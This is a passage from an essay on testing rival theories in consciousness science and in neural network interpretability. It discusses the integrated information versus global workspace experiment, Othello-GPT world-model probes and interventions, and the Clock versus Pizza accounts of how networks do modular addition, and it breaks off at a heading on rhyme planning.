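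Both theories mention the brain, so they fall outside Coltheart's terms. Each has a more abstract core (phi for one, broadcasting for the other), but the consortium thought these cores were hard to test directly, so it tested the claims about brain areas instead. The experiment is still relevant because the rivals publicly registered their predictions in advance, along with the criteria for passing or failing and what each outcome would mean.

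The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes and watched for rare targets. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The consortium scanned 120 people with fMRI and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they developed their methods on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

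The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Decoders could distinguish faces from objects using activity in either the back of the cortex or the prefrontal cortex, as both theories allow. They could also identify which way a face was turned using activity at the back, but not using prefrontal activity in the fMRI or electrode data. In the MEG data, the prefrontal decoder was right 35 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and that signal may have leaked from areas further back. This was a problem for workspace theory, because people plainly saw which way the faces were turned.

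The second prediction was about brain activity while a picture stays on the screen. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture lasted, and 25 of 657 electrodes there recorded it. That was enough to meet the prediction, although information about the direction of a face faded after half a second. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

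Ferrante and colleagues call the missing second burst the most substantial challenge to workspace theory. They doubt that their instruments failed to detect it, because electrodes recorded strong prefrontal responses when the same pictures appeared, and responses in visual areas when pictures vanished.

The third prediction from each theory, about synchrony between brain areas, failed. Integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronized with the areas that respond to faces or objects for as long as the picture was visible. The electrodes showed only low-frequency synchrony that lasted less than 0.75 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a short period of synchrony between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex, but the electrodes showed none in the agreed period. A different measure of connectivity, which the consortium had not registered as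 a test, gave results that fit workspace theory better.

### How the supporters replied

When the consortium presented the results in 2023, The New York Times (2023) reported that Stanislas Dehaene, who represented workspace theory, was "quite happy" with them. Melanie Boly thought that overall they confirmed the predictions of integrated information theory.

Chis-Ciure (2026) sets out their fuller replies in *No Support Beyond Reach*. Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi accepted that the synchrony prediction lacked support, but objected that only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the consortium had loosened its registered rule for including electrodes, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. Dehaene attributed workspace theory's failures to electrode coverage and the coarseness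 of the signals. He also questioned the assumption, which all parties had accepted beforehand, that people were conscious of each picture for as long as it was on the screen.

Twelve electrodes is indeed a small sample, but the loosened rule probably made little difference, since Ferrante and colleagues got similar results when they used only active electrodes. The prediction would still fail if it were moved to lower frequencies, because the synchrony they found there was brief and the theory had predicted that it would last. Dehaene's point about coverage is less persuasive for the missing second burst, because the prefrontal electrodes had recorded the first one well.

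Even this careful registration left gaps. According to Chis-Ciure, the registration's main table of predictions did not restrict the frequency of the synchrony, but the published article describes integrated information theory as predicting synchrony in the fast gamma range. The table also required synchrony for pictures of every duration, while the detailed analysis plans left out the half-second ones. If the consortium had found lasting synchrony at a low frequency, the two sides could have argued about whether it confirmed the prediction.

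### Deciding in advance what a failure would cost

Chis-Ciure's main complaint is that supporters tend to credit a success to the whole theory and blame a failure on the equipment or the analysis. Dehaene, for example, took a brief burst of prefrontal activity as confirmation of the workspace account but blamed the account's failed predictions on the measurements. Chis-Ciure proposes that a success should support only the parts of a theory that a failure would have counted against, and that researchers should record before the experiment which parts each outcome would count for or against.

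Probability theory supports a version of this rule and a version of Coltheart's warning about the consistency fallacy. If a theory makes passing a test more likely than its rival does, it also makes failing the test less likely, so a failure would count against it.

The gain and the loss need not be equally large, however. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 electrodes have a 30 percent chance of detecting the synchrony if it exists and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A detection would multiply the odds that the synchrony exists by 6 (0.30/0.05), while a failure to detect it would multiply them by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95). Boly and colleagues could therefore be right that the failure did little damage to their theory, even though a success would have been impressive.

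Chis-Ciure accepts such asymmetries. His rule requires only that supporters name some outcome that would have counted against the part of the theory they now say is supported, and even a very slight risk of that outcome is enough. So researchers also need to estimate beforehand how likely the experiment is to miss a real effect. Mack and colleagues used simulated brains to do this for their decoder. If the two sides had written down an estimate like the 30 percent above before the recordings, they would have known in advance how much a failure should count.

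The predictions in the synchrony test also did not meet Coltheart's requirement for a result that one theory predicts and the other predicts will not occur. Each theory predicted synchrony between a different pair of areas, so both predictions could fail, as they did, or both could succeed. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such an experiment can challenge both theories without helping anyone choose between them. They also point out that some other theories of consciousness share the predictions about the prefrontal cortex or the back of the cortex, so a result can count for or against several theories at once.

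The missing second burst is more useful for choosing between the two theories. Integrated information theory gave no reason to expect a burst in the prefrontal cortex when a picture vanished, though it didn't rule one out. On this point, the result therefore favours integrated information theory over the registered version of workspace theory. The brief synchrony at the back of the cortex counts against integrated information theory, but less strongly because the data came from 12 electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and called for a formal method of combining results that differ in reliability and in how central they are to a theory.

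*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, February 2026) describes plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice. It again sets thresholds for the evidence and interpretations of the outcomes in advance. Animal experiments could supply recordings from single neurons, which the human study lacked. Anyone who wants to defend the synchrony prediction by moving it to a lower frequency can register the new version before collecting new data. If the revised prediction passes, Chis-Ciure would count that as support for it, but the failure of the original would stay on the record.

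## Information that a network contains and information that it uses

Supporters of both theories of consciousness blamed some of their failed predictions on incomplete or coarse data. A complete recording would remove that excuse, but it might still not show how the system works. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understand.

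### A fully recorded microprocessor

The chip, the MOS 6502, ran early home computers and game consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that let them record every transistor while the chip started up one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of adding two numbers, and none is specialised for a game, but a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

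Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, and found some that varied strongly. They knew from the chip's design that the five they gave as examples were not directly related to brightness.

Averaging activity over regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does, produced rhythms much like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some of the connections and missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but explain little about how the chip processes information.

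The study is a good reason to doubt that collecting enough data will by itself produce an explanation. It is much weaker evidence about whether recordings can decide between theories, because Jonas and Kording didn't start with two theories of the chip and look for a measurement for which the theories predicted different results. They thought the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had guessed it.

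Suppose one engineer thinks a certain transistor belongs to a Donkey Kong circuit, and another thinks it helps to add numbers. The second can predict that the chip will get certain sums wrong in any program if this transistor is disabled. A video game is a poor test of that prediction because it involves so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been doing the same arithmetic operation at every step.

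### Three claims about information

Someone with complete access to a system might make three claims about a piece of information, each stronger than the one before:

1. The system contains the information, so an observer can read it from the system's activity.
2. The system uses the information to produce its behaviour.
3. A particular component plays a particular role in using it, such as adding two digits.

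Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* against treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. A successful probe supports only the first. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Neural networks can also encode properties of language that they don't need for the task they learned.

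Showing that a brain or network uses the information it contains usually requires an intervention. A recording can provide some evidence, as when a signal predicts the mistakes people make, but the signal might only accompany whatever causes the mistakes.

Interventions can also mislead. When researchers briefly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region. The immediate effect shows that the region affects those circuits, but not that it performs the operation the bird needs for singing.

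The effect of an intervention can also be smaller than the component's normal contribution. After researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components may partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 points once the first is removed, the total falls by only 1 point instead of 3. With full compensation, the total would not fall at all. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that an intervention that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the component had no role.

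To support the third claim, Hu and colleagues recommend first stating which operation the component performs. Researchers can then work out what should change when they alter the component, where and when, and what should stay the same.

### A network that predicts Othello moves

Researchers have tested all three kinds of claim on a network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Players must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another disc of their own, and then flip the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so it takes some work to figure out from a list of moves whose disc is on a given square.

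Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move only from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without being given the rules or shown a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

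Li and colleagues asked whether such a network relies on surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations between moves, or on an internal model of the board. Neither theory is stated in terms of layers or activations, so either could also describe a person who hears the moves from another room and has to call out a legal one.

The simplest version of the surface-statistics theory is that the network memorised whole games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. In games that were not in its training data, the copy predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

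This result rules out pure memorisation, but it leaves open the possibility of subtler correlations.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The moves determine the state of the board, so even a network with random weights preserves some information about it, and a powerful enough probe might compute the board state from that information. Li and colleagues therefore tried the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

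Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, made errors on at least 20 percent of squares in the trained network and 27 percent in the untrained one. More flexible probes reduced the error rate to 1.7 percent in the trained network, but no lower than 25 percent in the untrained one. Training had evidently made the board easier to read from the activations, though apparently only in a form too complicated for linear probes.

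The complication came from the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent when the labels were "black" and "white". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. But a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe can't use one direction in the activations to identify black discs on every turn.

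A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is absent, because the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form. Recordings alone showed that the trained network contained information about the board in an easily readable form, but they could not show that the network used this information to predict moves.

### Changing the board

Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. If the network used the board, it should then predict moves that were legal on the edited board. If it relied only on correlations between moves, there was no reason to expect this, because the list of moves had not changed.

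They tried this in 1,000 positions and counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted. After the edits, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This second result is especially hard to explain with the surface-statistics theory, because correlations learned from legal games should be a poor guide to impossible boards.

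Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also make the network treat an occupied square as empty.

Compensation by later layers could easily have hidden these effects. In one example from the first study, Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, but the next layer changed it back because it could still use unedited information about earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers. Someone who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network contained information about the board but didn't use it.

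The interventions are good reason to reject the theory that the network used only surface statistics. Even if the edits altered statistics that merely correlate with the colours of discs, those statistics would amount to a representation of the board. The network would need one for every square, and each would have to change whenever the disc there flipped and affect the legal moves exactly as the disc does.

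### Moves before the board

If the network always computed the state of the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues converted the activations in each layer into provisional moves. They then compared the first layer in which these moves were all correct with the first layer from which their probes could read every square correctly.

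From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. The result was similar when only 90 percent of the squares had to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

A shortcut could explain this. Late in the game, few squares are empty and each one is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might do well using only the empty squares and their immediate surroundings.

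The timing, which came from recordings alone, counts against the theory that the network always works out the board first. But only an intervention could show whether the network still used the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, the network made 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest that networks may switch between modelling the world and using shortcuts. The late edits make a complete switch unlikely in this case. They fit better with two possibilities that Nanda and colleagues raise. The network might run several circuits side by side, or early layers might produce a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

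### More networks and single neurons

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

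They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes. The result does make it less likely that the first finding was peculiar to one network. But they compared activations from the final layer, just before the output, where models that predict the same moves might have similar activations however they arrived at those moves. They also did not intervene on the models, so the comparison supports a claim only about what the models contain.

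Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested claims about the roles of individual neurons. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. For example, a neuron might be active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds the player's own. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move.

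This description was based only on recordings, so Singh and colleagues tested it. For each square, they chose two patterns, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to the first. If these neurons detect the first pattern, the move should become much less likely when only that pattern makes it legal, but not when only the second does.

For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move fell below 1 percent of its original probability in 7.7 percent of cases with the first pattern and 0.8 percent of cases with the second. The difference supports the proposed role, but in about two thirds of cases with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. Some of the remaining probability could also be due to compensation.

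### A board made of shortcuts

Singh and colleagues also describe a neuron, found earlier by Lin and others. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule must sometimes be wrong, because the move to A4 might have trapped discs only in some other direction. The surface-statistics theory predicts rough correlations of this sort, but the neuron's output describes part of the board. So the network may use many local shortcuts to build a representation of the board, then apply further local rules to find the legal moves.

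In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition that allows for such mixtures. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified state of the world from its activations. The model is learned if no equally simple function could read that state from the input, and emergent if none could read it from the output. It is causal if it determines at least some aspect of the output.

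The definition doesn't depend on how well the network performs, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences without any model of the game. Othello-GPT plausibly meets all four conditions. But a causal model need not determine all of a network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give Othello-GPT as an example of a network that has a world model and also uses unreliable shortcuts.

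In 2022, Li and colleagues asked whether networks "just" memorise surface statistics or rely on internal representations. There are at least three possible theories: the network uses only statistics, only the board, or both. The word "just" obscures the third. The edits are strong evidence against the first theory, and the timing of late moves is evidence against the second. The third remains plausible partly because it rules out so few results, like the theory that people categorise things using both exemplars and prototypes.

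A mixed theory would be easier to test if its supporters stated which process determines the moves at each stage. Suppose they claim that, late in the game, early layers use a shortcut that considers only nearby squares, and later layers correct the result using the whole board. Researchers could then edit the network's representation of a distant disc that affects whether a move is legal, repeating the edit in every layer. The final prediction should change, but the provisional moves in the early layers should stay the same. If those provisional moves changed too, that version of the mixed theory would be wrong.

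## Two accounts of how networks do modular addition

The rival theories of Othello-GPT were imprecise enough that the network could partly fit both. Researchers have more precise accounts of how networks do a simpler task, adding numbers on a clock face. Each account is a procedure that ends in a formula, so anyone can calculate where the two differ. In 2023 one group reported that some networks follow the first procedure and others the second. In 2025 another group examined the same networks and concluded that they all work the same way.

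### The Clock algorithm

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. So on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works with any other whole number in place of 12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network received two numbers, a and b, and scored each of the 59 possible answers. The highest-scoring one counted as the network's answer. Zhong and colleagues trained the networks on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs and discarded any network that made mistakes on the rest.

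In the networks studied most closely, training had arranged the numbers evenly around circles in the activations, like the hours on a clock. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the number a sits at angle wa and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees. The networks used several circles at once, each with a different w.

The Clock algorithm has three steps:

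1. Put a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles. The network has only coordinates to work with, so it has to multiply them: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by how close it is to the resulting angle. The score is cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87.

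Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier reported this algorithm in a similar transformer. They thought attention did the multiplying. This is plausible because an attention head multiplies the information from each position by a weight that depends on the input.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention always gave the two numbers equal weight. Attention could not multiply anything in this network, but it still learned to add perfectly. They proposed that it used a different procedure, which they called Pizza:

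1. Put a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Double the angle of that point.
4. Score each answer by how close it is to the doubled angle.

The halfway point works because all pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees. The point halfway between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, on the same line but the other side of the centre. Doubling these angles gives 30 and 390 degrees, which are both the position of the 1. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, hence the name.

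A network can approximately double an angle without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is fairly close to cos 2t. It can calculate the absolute values with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Halfway points differ in how far they are from the centre, and this distance carries through to the scores. The Pizza score for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

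which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. On an ordinary clock, the correct answers get these scores:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre. Every line passes through the centre, so all twelve answers score 0. For any other pair, the extra factor is the same for every answer, so Pizza ranks the answers in the same order as Clock.

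A trained network can make up for this weakness, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite anyway. A network could therefore answer every question correctly by either method, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which one it uses.

### Tests on two networks

Zhong and colleagues compared the equal-attention network with a standard one, in which training had set the attention. They first measured how the scores would change if they moved the position of a or b very slightly. In Pizza, the network averages the two positions before doing anything else, so moving either one should have the same effect. In Clock, the effect of moving a depends on b. Gradient symmetry, their measure of how well the two effects matched, was 99.37 percent in the equal-attention network and 33.36 percent in the standard one.

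They also checked whether the correct answer's score depended on the difference between a and b. They measured how much the score varied among pairs with the same difference, and divided that by how much it varied across all pairs. This ratio, "distance irrelevance", is 0 if the difference completely determines the score and close to 1 if it has almost no influence. It was 0.17 in the equal-attention network, as Pizza predicts, and 0.85 in the standard one.

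For a closer comparison, they kept one of the equal-attention network's three main circles at a time, removed all the others, and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

The two formulas overlap, so the 75 percent does not mean that the network was three-quarters Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated scores from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81 percent of their variance. The Clock formula would therefore have done about this well even if the network had followed Pizza exactly.

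With all but one circle removed, the equal-attention network answered 32.8 percent of the questions correctly, and it got none right at certain differences between a and b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

These results are good evidence that the two networks worked differently, and any of the results could have come out the other way. They are better evidence for Pizza in the equal-attention network than for Clock in the standard one. Zhong and colleagues say that symmetric gradients can rule out Clock, but asymmetric gradients do not establish it, because other procedures could also treat the two numbers differently.

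They also trained many networks with attention somewhere between equal and standard. As attention increased, the measures changed sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and the change came later in wider networks. But the type of attention did not fully determine the algorithm, because after several tries they got a very wide network with standard attention that met their definition of Pizza. They suggested that some networks might be hybrids, with Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

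### A Pizza network with Clock scores

Zhong and colleagues defined Pizza by its pattern of scores rather than by the exact steps that produce it. They reasoned that a network that starts by adding the two positions will tend to have the extra factor in its scores, whatever it does next. But this makes it risky to infer the steps from the scores, as a later study showed.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 equal-attention networks and examined one in detail. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in that network's scores and the Pizza formula only 86 percent, although by the earlier reasoning it should have had Pizza scores.

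To find out why, Yip and colleagues split each ReLU unit's output into two parts, using the fact that ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|. The scores from the |x| part fitted Pizza much better, at 99 percent compared with 85 percent. The network was averaging positions and doubling angles, but something else was obscuring the pattern.

The cause was that most neurons responded mainly to one circle but also weakly to a second, on which the angle between neighbouring numbers was twice as large. The weaker response adds a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)) to the score. This term helps the correct answer most when a and b are opposite each other on the first circle, which is where Pizza fails.

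Suppose the second response has half the weight of the first. The factor multiplying the Clock score is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − ½cos(w(a−b)), which is 0.69 for 10 + 3, 0.5 for 1 + 7, and between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. Because this factor is nearly constant, the resulting scores look like Clock scores, even though the procedure never adds two angles by multiplying coordinates.

This fits the 99 percent Zhong and colleagues reported, because removing all the circles except one also removed any such correction. They had noticed similar secondary circles in their equal-attention network, but these contributed little by the end of training.

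Yip and colleagues also worked out how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly when the halfway point lies in the neuron's preferred direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. The preferred directions are spread around the circle, so summing the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. In the network they studied most closely, this estimate was off by 3 to 5 percent.

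### The 2025 reanalysis

If a Pizza network can have Clock-like scores, a network that researchers had labelled Clock might actually use Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025) that this had happened.

They grouped the neurons in each network by the circle they responded to, then looked at each group's activity as a whole, just before the ReLU step. In a Clock network, all pairs with the same sum should produce the same activity, so the 3,481 pairs should form a circle. In a Pizza network, the pairs should fill a disc, with pairs of nearly opposite numbers close to the centre.

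Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and plotted one group of neurons from each, and both plots showed a disc. In both groups, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on this distance as the distinguishing feature of Pizza.

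The finding also held when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds more networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a statistical measure of distance. The equal-attention and standard networks differed by 0.03, while both differed by at least 0.17 from a third type of network, which receives the two positions side by side without averaging them.

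They also proved a theorem about which shapes are possible. It has three conditions:

- The input to each neuron in the first layer is a wave in a plus a wave in b, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). The offsets φ and ψ set where each wave peaks.
- The two offsets have the same probability distribution, as we might expect given that a + b = b + a.
- The offsets vary over a continuous range, and do not just take a few fixed values.

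Under these conditions, the group's activity almost certainly has one of two forms. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, it is the Pizza disc. Otherwise it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. The Clock circle is impossible. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that trained networks met the conditions, so they concluded that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

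The theorem helps less in ruling out Clock than it seems, because the first condition already excludes it. Clock requires a product of something that depends on a and something that depends on b, and a sum of two separate waves contains no such product. The case against Clock therefore depends on whether real neurons meet that condition.

The first-layer neurons are mostly sums of waves. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted such sums very closely to the first-layer neurons of many networks, including ones with standard attention (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*). Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons' real values with the fitted ones didn't make the network less accurate. This intervention suggests that a network with standard attention doesn't need a product in its first layer to get the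 right answers.

But the match is not perfect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in the standard networks respond partly to a wave in a + b, as Clock would produce. They think attention does a little multiplication, but too weakly for all the neurons to depend on it.

They also repeated the two older tests on their own networks. Neither test always separated the standard networks from the equal-attention ones, but gradient symmetry still separated them fairly well. This may be possible even though both kinds of network have the same disc, because the disc shows a network's activity for the 59 numbers it was trained on, whereas a gradient shows what would happen if a number's position moved slightly. Two functions can agree at every point we check and still have different slopes there. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and at 1, but their slopes differ at both points.

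The disc also doesn't explain what happened when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the standard network. If the network had only a Pizza disc, it should have failed for pairs that were nearly opposite on the remaining circle, because there was no second circle to correct the errors.

### Were there ever two algorithms?

One way to reconcile the two groups is to treat Clock and Pizza as one algorithm described twice. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter paper from the 2025 group, calls them "different parameterizations".

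As descriptions, though, they are clearly different. Given 1 + 7 and a single clock face, Clock produces 8 and Pizza produces no answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a general rule that two accounts are equivalent if anything that implements one also implements the other. Clock and Pizza are not equivalent under this rule, because a program that multiplied coordinates would implement Clock without finding a halfway point.

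Sun and Toneva add that the answer depends on how much detail we include in an account. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each procedure and scored how hard it was to tell the networks apart by their activations. The score averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted. Whether two ways of sorting count as different procedures depends on whether we care about the order of the steps or only that the list gets sorted.

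McCracken and colleagues described modular addition abstractly enough to cover both algorithms. They based their description on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each circle in a network gives high scores to a set of answers, and only the correct answer scores highly on every circle. The number of circles a network needs grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus.

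This is informative because a network could have learned to add without circles, and some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained apparently did. But it doesn't show how a network finds the right angle on each circle, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. In May 2025 McCracken and colleagues still wrote that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could find the angle, and they placed the shared solution at Marr's computational level. The claim that the circuits themselves are the same came later.

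Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that all these networks approximate one mathematical map, from the positions of a and b to the position of their sum. But that is true of any network that adds correctly using circles, so it gives us no reason to think the networks share an algorithm. Serial and parallel searches both find the eggs on a shopping list, even though they are different algorithms.

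There are two algorithms, but that doesn't settle whether there are two kinds of network. The 2023 conclusion about which network uses which algorithm looks half wrong. The reanalysis supports Pizza for the equal-attention network, but the label "Clock" for the standard network has lost most of its support, because that network's neurons form a disc and a Pizza procedure with a correction can also produce Clock-like scores.

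The 2023 tests did detect real differences between the networks, which differ in their gradients, in the small waves in a + b, and in how they behave with one circle left. It may be more accurate to say that nearly all these networks average the two positions and that those with standard attention also multiply a little. Henson's first memory scan similarly detected a real difference between conditions, but it probably came from a different process than the one he first proposed.

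Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and other researchers still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm. In November 2026 Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to check which algorithm their networks had learned. They got values between 0.976 and 0.990 and concluded that none of the networks used Pizza. But their networks received the two positions side by side, and both Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would have expected the distance to matter little in that design.

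An experiment that combines two existing interventions would be more useful. Researchers could remove all but one circle from the original standard network, then replace the input to each first-layer neuron with the best-fitting sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Before the replacement, the network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference between the numbers. If the network then began to fail on nearly opposite pairs, the small amount of multiplication would have been helping it get those answers right, and Zhong and colleagues would have been partly right about Clock. If nothing changed, there would be very little reason left to think the network multiplies at all.

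## Whether language models plan a rhyme before writing the line

The networks in the addition dispute did only one small task, but researchers now disagree in a similar way about how full-sized language models write rhyming couplets. A language model writes one token at a time, yet the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end with a rhyme. One theory, improvisation, is that the model picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. The other, planning, is that it picks the word earlier and writes the line to lead up to it. Either theory could describe a human poet equally well, and either method can produce a good couplet.

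### What the theories predict

Suppose the first line ends with "grab it". The line break that follows is also a token, so the network computes activations there before it writes any of the second line. It can then use those activations when it generates later tokens.

If the model plans, its activations near the end of the first line should represent a candidate rhyme such as "rabbit". Replacing that candidate with another word should change the last word of the second line and some of the words before it, because the model chooses them to lead up to the rhyme. If the model improvises, it has no candidate at that stage, and the rhyme should not affect the earlier words in the second line.

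The theories also share some predictions. The first line determines the sound of the rhyme, so even a model that improvises must eventually get the sound from that line. Both theories therefore predict that activations near the end of the first line contain the sound, and that changing it there will change the rhyme. Evidence for planning has to show more, such as that the model chose a particular word early or that this choice affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

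### Claude 3.5 Haiku

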